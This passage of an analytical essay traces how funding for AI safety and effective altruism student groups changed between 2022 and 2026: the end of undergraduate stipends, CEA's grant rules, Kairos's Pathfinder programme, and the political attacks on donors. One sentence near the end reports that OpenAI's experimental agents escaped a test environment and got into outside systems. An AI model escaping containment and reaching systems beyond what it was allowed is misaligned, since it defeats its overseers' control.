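Advocacy can also change beliefs without any salary. In *Self-Persuasion*, Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022) studied international debating competitions, which assign speakers to one side of a question at random. The debaters were experienced and knew this, but they still shifted their view of the facts towards the side they had to defend and became more confident in its case. The effect persisted after an hour of argument with the other side, and when the reward for accurate answers was ten times larger.

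An organizer who chooses which side to argue and explains it to newcomers every week could easily drift further toward it. On this evidence, much of the drift would come from the explaining, so volunteers would be at risk too. A stipend would add to the drift mainly by paying for more hours of teaching. A group could reduce the risk by having its facilitators take turns arguing that the danger from AI is small.

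### Other people paid to recruit students

Open Philanthropy's remark that undergraduates are seldom paid to run clubs is fair if it refers to running a discussion group part-time, but it is less true of recruiting other students. Hillel, the Jewish campus organization, pays student interns to get to know Jewish classmates who rarely come to its events. Political campaigns hire students to sign up voters and volunteers. AI companies, including Google and Anthropic, recruit student ambassadors to promote their products. Christian ministries such as Cru rely more on full-time staff, usually graduates, who raise their own salaries from donors.

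Hillel's interns are the closest comparison, because their work also consists largely of befriending people for a purpose. But they work for an organization that most Jewish students have heard of, often with professional staff in the same building, so a student who accepts a coffee from an intern can probably guess who is behind it. The same is true when an ambassador demonstrates Google's software. In both cases, onlookers can take the sponsor's interest into account, as they do in Bénabou and Tirole's model.

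The president of an AI safety club looks like any other club president, so newcomers can't take the stipend into account unless somebody tells them about it. If they knew, they would give the organizer less credit for generosity.

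## Undergraduate stipends end, December 2024

On 10 December 2024, Rose announced that Open Philanthropy would stop offering new stipends to undergraduate organizers at the end of the month. It would also hand over the funding of EA groups to CEA.

Anyone who applied by 31 December could still receive a stipend on the old terms, generally until the end of the academic year. After that, AI safety groups could ask Open Philanthropy for expenses such as food and retreats, but not for undergraduates' pay. EA groups could no longer apply to Open Philanthropy for any funding. Open Philanthropy would still pay non-students to organize full-time for groups outside EA.

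Rose's announcement had not distinguished undergraduates from graduate students. He corrected it on 21 January 2025, calling this an oversight, and confirmed that graduate students who ran groups outside EA could still receive stipends. He wrote that paying them was less unconventional and that he thought they gave up more on average by spending time on a club. Universities routinely pay graduate students to teach, so a stipend for leading a reading group looks fairly ordinary. In the six weeks before the correction, a doctoral student with an AI safety group could have rushed to meet a deadline that didn't affect them, or decided against applying.

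### EA groups return to CEA

Rose gave staff time as the main reason for moving the EA groups. His team now made grants in more areas than in 2022, and student groups took a lot of work to fund well. CEA's staff already mentored organizers and ran their retreats, so they knew more about the groups than a foundation could learn from application forms. The move also suited Good Ventures, which wanted to focus on fewer strategies, though Rose stressed that it was not withdrawing from EA student groups.

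The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) did not take over the part-time stipends, although it had already taken over paying the two full-time EA university organizers. CEA's University Groups Team thought that paying organizers could be valuable, especially alongside mentoring, but it shared some of Open Philanthropy's concerns and lacked the staff to set up a system. The team planned to study the question and hoped to publish more by the summer of 2025. CEA's current rules for group grants still exclude pay for anyone's time and refer organizers who want a salary to a list of other funders.

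Expense money for EA groups also came with more conditions. Open Philanthropy had let organizers decide how to spend it, while CEA sets limits for each kind of expense. At San Francisco prices, a group can spend up to $6 a person on snacks at an event and $20 a person on a meal. CEA normally covers only one or two meals a semester, so the weekly restaurant dinners of 2022 would not qualify. A two-night retreat can cost up to $150 a person. CEA won't pay for coworking space.

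To get a grant, a group needs an organizer who has passed a 20- to 25-minute interview about EA and how to run a group. About three-quarters of active lead organizers pass. AI safety groups can't apply, but an EA group can use its grant to run an AI safety course.

The Centre for Effective Altruism soon interrupted the new arrangement, announcing in *Important announcement for groups pause of grant payouts* (2025) that it would pay no group grants in June or July. It expected this to affect mainly universities with terms starting around then, in countries such as Australia, Brazil and India. Payments resumed on 11 August, according to the Centre's *Apply now group support grants are back* (2025), with priority for groups whose term began that month.

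### What the survey could settle

Rose called the decision on stipends difficult. In Open Philanthropy's survey, organizers had expressed mixed opinions of the stipends. They said the money had led to a substantive but not enormous increase in their motivation and hours, and some could not have organized without it, but they also reported disapproval on campus.

Rose did not publish the number of respondents, the questions or the size of any effect, and these details are not in Open Philanthropy's programme pages or CEA's account of the transfer. A "substantive" increase could therefore mean two extra hours a week or eight.

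The missing numbers matter because stipends appeared to increase organizers' hours but also to put some students off. Suppose a stipend leads an organizer to work 20% more hours, which would attract 20% more members. The gain disappears if the stipend puts off one in six of the students who would otherwise have joined. If hours and membership would both double, the stipend would have to put off half of those students to cancel the gain. Open Philanthropy had some evidence about hours but only organizers' impressions of how many students the pay put off, so it could not do this calculation with any confidence.

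### Weirdness points

Rose explained his choice as "spending weirdness points wisely". He did not want organizers who were already presenting unconventional ideas to have to defend their pay as well.

The phrase comes from Peter Wildeford's 2014 essay *You have a set amount of "weirdness points". Spend them wisely*. Wildeford argued that listeners have limited tolerance for strangeness, and that one odd thing about a person makes everything else about them seem odder. Someone who urges friends to become vegan, support open borders and pay to have their bodies frozen after death will meet a lot of resistance. Wildeford guessed that the same person would do better to choose one cause and be conventional in other ways. An AI safety organizer has to tell classmates that AI might cause human extinction, so on this view it is a mistake to also ask them to accept a salaried club president.

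Wildeford admitted that his evidence was not very strong. Some readers replied that people don't have a fixed stock of tolerance, and that an unorthodox opinion can make people more willing to listen, especially the independent thinkers a new movement most needs. In 2022 Wildeford wrote that people had taken the essay more seriously than he wanted, and that EA was by then established enough to benefit from being weird.

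Another reader objected that "weird" combines several judgments, such as finding someone unserious and finding them untrustworthy. A student can think an organizer's views on AI are strange and still believe that he holds them sincerely, but she may start to doubt his sincerity if she learns that a foundation pays him. Bénabou and Tirole's model predicts this kind of doubt, which is a better reason for ending stipends than weirdness because it applies even to listeners who enjoy strange ideas.

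### Why food and retreats survived

Rose supported his argument by citing Rosenfeld, who had complained in 2022 about constantly having to defend EA spending and had since become his colleague at Open Philanthropy. But the spending Rosenfeld had to defend included a flight to a conference and a weekend away for students. Rosenfeld brought up organizers' pay in a separate argument about how money affects beliefs. His experience is therefore at least as good a reason to cut retreats, which Open Philanthropy kept funding, as to end stipends.

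Rose thought these expenses were better value than stipends. He could have argued that students can donate their time much more easily than $3,000 for a retreat. Many organizers will keep doing much of their work if a funder withdraws their stipends, but a retreat probably won't happen without funding. This reasoning is weaker for offices, since some universities lend clubs a room for free.

### Is it wasteful to look frugal?

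Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, objected within two hours. He argued that a funder wastes money if it gives up cost-effective grants to look frugal, because it then has to spend more elsewhere to do the same good. He also thought organizers would now have more to explain. Instead of saying that they received a stipend because it was cost-effective, they would have to say that paying organizers made sense by the club's own principles, but that the funder had stopped because people found it weird. Habryka expected this to lose more respect in the long run than the stipends had, since people admire those who stick to their principles.

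Zach Stein-Perlman replied that the argument was circular. He said Open Philanthropy's principle was to do whatever it expected to have the best results, including indirect results such as a club's reputation. If it believed that ending stipends would do more good overall, it was following that principle, even if it gave reputation too much weight.

Stein-Perlman is right that when a student stays away because the president is paid, the club loses something and a funder should count that loss. But his reply does not show that Open Philanthropy gave the loss the right weight, and Rose did not publish enough for anyone else to check.

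Habryka objected that the same reasoning could excuse a movement for misdescribing its own principles whenever it expected the false version to make people behave better. He also found it awkward that the funder feared putting off the same students an EA club hoped to teach about cost-effectiveness. He wrote that the club would in effect be telling these students that it would have paid its organizers but had expected the students not to understand.

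Habryka's argument is a good objection to hiding an unpopular practice, but Open Philanthropy ended the practice and published its reason. The stipends had led to some hiding, since organizers were reluctant to mention them to other students. The argument also assumes that those students were mistaken. If they reasonably trust a paid advocate less, the funder isn't pandering to ignorance by ending the pay. The objection also applies less to AI safety clubs, which teach students about AI and make no special claim to spend money well.

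One commenter suggested reading Habryka's criticism in light of a long conflict between Good Ventures and his organization, Lightcone, which Good Ventures had apparently stopped funding. The commenter, an outsider, warned that this account might be very inaccurate. The conflict could explain why Habryka was so critical, but his argument doesn't depend on it.

### What an extra hour costs

A commenter, David T, questioned Habryka's premise that stipends were cost-effective. He pointed out that paid organizers may do more work than volunteers, but not enough more to justify the cost. A student paid $24 an hour, the middle of Open Philanthropy's last American undergraduate range, for 300 hours a year would cost the funder $7,200, but how much extra work that buys depends on how much the student would have done for free.

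| Hours the student would have worked unpaid | Extra hours the stipend buys | Cost of each extra hour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | $24 |
| 150 | 150 | $48 |
| 250 | 50 | $144 |

Some of the organizers in Open Philanthropy's survey belonged in the first row. The organizer who said in 2023 that funding had at least doubled their hours belonged in the second row, or between the first and second. Rose's description of the average effect as "not enormous" suggests that many others belonged in lower rows.

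Even $144 an hour might be worth paying if the extra work changes careers that the funder values at hundreds of thousands of dollars. Habryka recalled Open Philanthropy staff telling him that university groups were substantially better than most of its other grants. He inferred that, reputation aside, stipends would still be among its best uses of money, but said he would change his mind if someone there disagreed.

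But staff could have been right about university groups as a whole even if stipends were the least valuable part of the spending. David T noted that Rose had rated other campus spending more highly, and that ending stipends would leave more money for it. He also thought the calculation should include reputation. An organizer's main job is to attract people to an altruistic cause, so pay that makes the organizer look less altruistic interferes with the work it funds.

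David T has the stronger argument, because Rose's evidence that stipends increased hours doesn't show whether they were worth the money. Rose himself wrote that stipends provided meaningful value and that other funders might reasonably decide differently.

### Students who need the money

A commenter called Jason proposed paying only students in financial need, at the university's normal student wage. He worried that EA organizations would miss some of the best job candidates if only students with family money could afford to organize.

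His proposal also addresses much of David T's objection. A student who would otherwise need a campus job may have no time to volunteer, so very little of the work the funder pays for would have been done for free.

Identifying these students is harder. Weronika, an EA organizer who replied to CEA's post, would probably have failed both of Jason's tests, which were receiving need-based financial aid and giving up a paid job to organize. She didn't consider herself in financial difficulty, but she had expected to need a job eventually to cover her living costs, and didn't think she could combine it with studying and running a group. She was the group's only organizer, and called her Open Philanthropy grant a "game changer".

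Readers of CEA's post disagreed about how common such cases were. One guessed that few of the organizers who applied did so because they needed the money to get by. Another replied that students can need a job without being in financial difficulty, and cited a 2024 survey of 10,000 British students in which 56% of full-time undergraduates had paid work, averaging 14.5 hours a week. A student with a job like that who also organized for ten hours would be working nearly 25 hours a week on top of a degree. The second reader acknowledged that students often serve on club committees unpaid, but estimated that this usually takes two to five hours a week and that the members share the work.

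Joris Pijpers, who led CEA's work on university groups, told Weronika she was probably right that some organizers depended on stipends, and said he needed to find out how many. Open Philanthropy's survey had found some who did, but Rose did not report how many.

### The terms for 2025

The table compares Open Philanthropy's last terms before the change with those it published for 2025. The hourly figures are for part-time organizers.

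| | Before | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| US undergraduates | $21–$27 an hour | No stipend |
| US graduate students | $25–$32 an hour | $25–$32 an hour |
| UK undergraduates | £15–£19 an hour | No stipend |
| UK graduate students | £18–£23 an hour | £18–£23 an hour |
| Usual group expenses per year | $2,000–$40,000 | $2,000–$10,000 |
| EA groups | Eligible | Referred to CEA |

Graduate students therefore kept the same rates. One who organized for 300 hours in the United States would still receive $7,500 to $9,600, while an undergraduate doing the same work would receive nothing. An AI safety group could keep a paid leader if it had a willing doctoral student, which excluded groups at colleges without graduate students.

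The top of the usual range for expense requests fell from $40,000 to $10,000, which may not have been a deep cut. Open Philanthropy described both figures as common requests, not limits, and noted in 2025 that some larger groups needed more. The earlier range also included EA groups.

Saul Munn, a reader interested in student forecasting clubs, asked whether the new rules covered groups focused on neither EA nor AI safety. Open Philanthropy's 2025 terms included forecasting and biosecurity clubs, with the same expense money and stipends for graduate students.

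It is unclear how much money the decision saved. Open Philanthropy never broke down the fellowship's published total into stipends and expenses, and the savings would have appeared gradually as existing grants ran out. Open Philanthropy closed the programme on 22 July 2025, less than seven months after the 2025 terms took effect, and referred AI safety groups to Kairos.

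## Kairos takes over, July 2025 to December 2026

Open Philanthropy closed its university programme on 22 July 2025, writing that it still thought student groups and their organizers were doing extremely impactful work. It believed that organizers benefited from more active support than it had given them, and that Kairos was better placed to provide it. Open Philanthropy already preferred to hand its small grants over to other organizations, as it had done with those for EA groups, but it had not previously seen a clear candidate to fund the AI safety groups.

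Small grants take a large funder a lot of time. Coefficient Giving has since told applicants for its grantmaking jobs that they would probably direct more than $30 million in their first year, which would mean more than 6,000 decisions if each grant were $5,000.

Kairos was about a year old. Its Fieldbuilder Support Program had paired new organizers with experienced ones for three weeks or more, and Kairos counted participants at over 35 universities. Kairos still had only three people in January 2026, and it also ran SPAR, a remote research training programme with 309 participants in autumn 2025. Most of the extra support therefore had to come from the mentors it recruited.

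### How Pathfinder works

Pathfinder combined the mentoring programme with Open Philanthropy's funding. Each main organizer of a group applies separately. According to Kairos' *Apply for Pathfinder Fall '26!*, the form takes about an hour and asks applicants to record spoken answers to two short questions. Kairos makes most decisions without a call. For autumn 2026, applications closed on 28 July, decisions were due by 3 August and the programme began on 7 August, so students could know before term whether they had funding.

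Kairos then pairs each fellow with a mentor, typically someone who has organized a group for at least a year. Under the 2025 terms in Kairos' *Apply as a Mentor*, the two had three weekly hour-long calls and then spoke less often for the rest of the semester. Kairos paid mentors $100 for the first three calls and $300 for continuing. Mentors also had a half-hour call with Kairos staff about once a month.

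A group gets $500 to start. The organizer then drafts a budget with the mentor's help, and Kairos bases the longer-term funding on it. Most groups spend the money with the capped card from BERI. A group with its own legal entity receives a grant instead, but being an official university club doesn't count as having a legal entity.

Selected graduate students can also receive stipends. Kairos' form for experienced organizers, *Apply for a Pathfinder Support Grant*, asks how many graduate students will spend at least 15 hours a week on the group, excluding research. If that is the threshold for a stipend, it is far higher than Open Philanthropy's minimum of ten hours over a semester.

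Organizers who have already taken part and don't need a mentor can apply for just the funding by submitting a budget. Groups can also request extra money for a single activity, such as a hackathon. In *Pathfinder Support Grants* (2025), Kairos promised decisions within a month. For spring 2026, however, organizers who applied by 23 November could expect Kairos to finish processing their applications by 2 February, ten weeks later.

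Open Philanthropy had done most of its checking before it sent a student a lump sum. With Pathfinder, a mentor can notice within weeks that a group has stopped meeting, and the card records what the organizer buys. But the mentor also helps write the request for money, so the role is closer to adviser than auditor. A current organizer can be a mentor and a mentee at the same time, according to Kairos' *Apply to be a mentor for Pathfinder*. These arrangements are good at catching waste and inactivity, but they would not necessarily catch an organizer who pressures newcomers or hides doubts.

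### More money without undergraduate stipends

In autumn 2025 Pathfinder had 65 fellows at 51 universities in 11 countries. By October, Kairos had distributed more than $1.4 million to groups. That averages about $27,000 for each of the 51 universities, or $14,000 for each of the nearly 100 groups in its wider network. Both averages are above the $2,000 to $10,000 a year that Open Philanthropy had described as a common request, perhaps because a few large groups or graduate stipends raised them. Kairos' *Head of Talent Operations*, a job advertisement from June 2026, gives the same $1.4 million figure, so Kairos had probably not updated it for the spring round.

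Open Philanthropy recommended $195,000 for Kairos's general support in June 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *Grant*. Kairos must have had other money for the groups, since it gave them seven times that amount within a few months. In September 2026, Kairos announced a two-year, $50 million commitment from Coefficient Giving. The money also supports SPAR, workshops, a residency for people with general skills and a planned incubator for new organizations.

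Kairos' *Head of Groups*, another job advertisement from that month, puts the funding for university groups at $9.5 million over the next two years. Open Philanthropy's fellowship had spent $5.9 million on EA and AI safety groups together in a little over two years, so AI safety groups alone can expect considerably more than both kinds of group received when undergraduates were paid. Divided equally among 100 groups, the money would be $47,500 a year for each. Actual grants may be much smaller, because Kairos wants to start more groups and may use some of the money for regional staff.

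Kairos has published a rough count of its past participants who work full-time at core AI safety organizations. It searched for them with an AI agent, checked the results by hand, and found around 80. Kairos had trained more than 1,200 people, so about 7% had such jobs, although many of the others were presumably still studying. The count combines all of Kairos's programmes, and the share who came through Pathfinder is unknown.

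Kairos believes that it deserves most of the credit for a large fraction of these careers. It cites surveys taken before and after its programmes, and the many people who had dealt with no other organization on their way into the field. Neither shows what these people would have done without Kairos. Kairos selects people who already care about AI safety, and some would have found another way in. Running the same search on applicants it narrowly rejected would give a rough comparison.

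One commenter on the announcement questioned whether these careers are a benefit at all. The commenter imagined that AI companies need nine people making AI more powerful for every safety researcher. If salaries attract plenty of people to the nine jobs, the companies could be short only of safety researchers, and training more of them might speed AI up. A student organizer replied that Kairos screens for people who want AI to go well, and also supports policy and political work. The organizer thought that accidentally training one person to make AI more powerful for each safety researcher would still be worthwhile, because safety is more neglected. The commenter thought this missed the point, and wanted a robust programme to encourage people to leave jobs where they were making things worse.

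### Who gets paid in 2026

Kairos had not restored undergraduate stipends when it recruited for autumn 2026. The terms Ogar (2026) listed that July in *Pathfinder Fellowship 2026 for Students* still limit stipends to graduate students. Undergraduates might find money through *Capacity-building grants for AI risk*, a listing on an EA website that invites individuals to apply for part-time projects and includes groups in the work it covers, though it does not specifically offer pay for running a student club.

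Under the 2025 terms, undergraduates could earn up to $400 for mentoring organizers of other groups. Even this payment may have ended, since in July 2026 the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's listing *Mentor, Pathfinder Fellowship* classified the role as volunteering, though the board may classify any role with such a small fee that way.

Kairos is more generous with non-cash support. It brings leading organizers to workshops in the San Francisco Bay Area, where they meet people from AI safety organizations. Fellows also get career advice from mentors, some of whom have worked at Anthropic or at METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. Kairos is planning residencies where organizers would learn from other groups and help them. An ambitious student might value these contacts more than a few thousand dollars, especially if they lead to a job.

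Pay has grown among professionals. The head of groups will earn at least $140,000 a year, about as much as 19 undergraduates would have received for 300 hours each at $24 an hour. Managing millions of dollars could justify that salary, but it illustrates how money has moved from students to the staff who support them. Kairos also wants to fund regional organizers, who would each serve several groups and whom newcomers would probably recognize as paid staff.

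Kairos also pays for a search for new founders. In *Help us launch AI safety university groups by referring potential founders*, Chin and Rodskog (2026) announced a project to find students at universities with no group and help them apply to Pathfinder. They asked readers to refer even unlikely candidates but did not mention a reward. Kairos offers $5,000 to anyone who refers a successful candidate for its staff jobs, once the new employee has stayed for six months, but that offer doesn't cover founders of student groups.

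Other funders have money that could reach campuses. *AI safety funder bulletin*, a summer 2026 digest, estimates that Coefficient Giving gave $400 million to AI safety in 2025, roughly three-quarters of the total for the funders it lists. Coefficient Giving's share is likely to fall to a little over half in 2026, because Longview Philanthropy expects to move about $350 million and the new OpenAI Foundation about $250 million. These totals partly overlap, and because they cover the whole field, they don't show that other donors have begun to support student clubs.

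Companies and universities contribute in other ways. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI support the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*, which has more than $10 million for independent research. That might cover a club's research project, but not its weekly dinners. Universities have provided rooms, as at Georgia Tech, and course credit, as at Stanford. Kairos says it provides most of the support that AI safety groups receive.

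### What happened when undergraduate pay ended

Autumn 2025 was the first term in which most undergraduate organizers would have had no stipend from the main funder. The available counts suggest the number of groups grew anyway.

| Date | Number | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | About 20 | Campuses with AI safety groups, according to the Washington Post |
| Spring 2025 | About 50 | Groups in Kairos's network |
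| Autumn 2025 | Nearly 100 | Groups in Kairos's network |
| Autumn 2025 | 65 | Pathfinder fellows |
| September 2026 | Nearly 100 | Groups in Kairos's network |
| September 2026 | Over 100 | Pathfinder organizers per semester |

The end of stipends did not cause campus groups to collapse. But the transfer may partly explain why the number of groups appeared to double in 2025. Kairos counted about 50 groups when it offered only advice and training. A few months later, Open Philanthropy began sending groups to Kairos for money, and some existing groups may have joined its network then. The later figure of "nearly 100" also appeared in advertisements almost a year apart, so Kairos may not have recounted.

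The rise in organizers from 65 to over 100 is easier to interpret, but it depends on how many applicants Kairos accepts as well as how many students want to organize. It also doesn't measure how much each organizer does. For example, two volunteers who each give a club four hours a week contribute less time than one paid organizer who gives it ten.

Public interest in AI grew rapidly over the same period. SPAR received 6,000 applications for its autumn 2026 round, up from 2,400 six months earlier. Applicants mentioned Anthropic's Claude Mythos model and a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's experimental agents escaped a test environment and got into outside systems. Kairos thought many of the extra applications were weaker, but the number of strong ones had also increased. With so many more students interested, groups could grow even if the loss of stipends made each student less likely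 to organize.

If undergraduates' hours fell after mid-2025 while those of graduate students, who could still be paid, held steady at the same universities, rising interest in AI could not easily explain the difference, though the two groups might have responded differently to news about AI. Much of the data needed for this comparison probably exists, because Kairos asks applicants how many hours a week they can give, and Open Philanthropy used estimated hours to set stipends.

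Students' time still seems to be a constraint on starting new groups. Chin and Rodskog, who are looking for founders, counted groups at only 37 of the top 100 American universities and listed 36 universities and colleges as priorities for new ones. They think capable students are put off by how much time a new group takes and by having to become "the AI safety person" on campus. For promising groups, they are prepared to do some of the organizing themselves or send volunteers from other campuses.

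A stipend would help a student who needs a campus job. It might do little for the students Chin and Rodskog describe, who are busy with other ambitious goals and could probably earn more elsewhere. Nobody has published how many potential founders are in either group, so the effect on poorer students is unmeasured.

Successful organizers may also leave sooner. Kairos used to expect its most promising participants to take one to three years to start having an impact. It now expects five to nine months, partly because more people are making risky moves such as dropping out of university to work on AI safety. Leaving early is good for a funder who expects dangerous AI soon, but it can hurt the student if the job doesn't last, and the club has to find another leader.

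### Political attacks on the donors

In September 2026 the Trump administration began a campaign against effective altruism, after several AI leaders called for slower development. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reported that the Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, accused organizations linked to the movement of belonging to a "Doomer Industrial Complex" pushing for tougher regulation.

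In October, a student newspaper at Stanford published *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026), about an open letter in which 1,300 AI company employees asked the government to slow automated AI development. Wang linked the nonprofits that helped organize the letter to the EA movement through their staff's previous jobs, their donors and accounts on the EA Forum. These links show that people know and fund each other, but they don't establish that anyone planned a deceptive campaign.

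These attacks mainly targeted AI companies, nonprofits and political groups. They did not revive the 2023 argument about paying students, but a reporter using Wang's method could easily trace a campus group's funding through Kairos to Coefficient Giving. Undergraduate organizers no longer receive stipends, but they may still have to explain why one donor funds so many clubs with the same message.

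The message has become less unusual. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) cites a poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. Rose's "weirdness" argument against stipends is weaker when most of the public shares some of the worry. But people may be more likely to suspect that a paid advocate is insincere now that AI safety is a partisan target.

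### One funder, one intermediary

Using one intermediary has practical advantages because Kairos can compare groups, pass on what works and connect isolated organizers with others. A two-year commitment also lets it plan beyond the next semester. But a group that Kairos rejects has few obvious alternatives.

Kairos thanked Coefficient Giving for "substantially shaping the strategy" behind its expansion, so the groups were not independent of the funder's views even though their grants now came through an intermediary. Kairos had grown to 12 people by September 2026 and aimed for 18 by the end of the year. One commenter warned that growing so quickly could leave its leaders with an organization they didn't know how to steer. Another feared Kairos was spreading itself thin and overestimating how clearly it could define success in so many new areas.

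The money is also exposed to the stock market. Stan (2026) reported in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that the next wave of AI safety philanthropy depends on AI companies listing their shares. Campus groups that warn about these companies could therefore come to rely partly on the companies' valuations. The Future Fund's collapse showed how quickly a fortune tied to one company can disappear, though Coefficient Giving already had other sources of wealth.

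The greater pressure on an individual student may come from the number of opportunities that now involve Kairos. It funds the club, chooses the mentor, runs workshops and research training, and recommends people to employers. It is also testing Talent Commons, a database of promising participants and job applicants shared among organizations in the field. Students can see their profiles and opt out, and Kairos tells applicants for group funding that refusing to share their data won't affect the decision.

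Undergraduates who come to doubt the case for AI risk no longer have a stipend to lose, but they might still lose, or fear losing, a recommendation or an invitation if they voice their doubts. Kairos says it values changing its mind and being honest about uncertainty. It could make that claim more credible by continuing to fund organizers who openly disagree with it.
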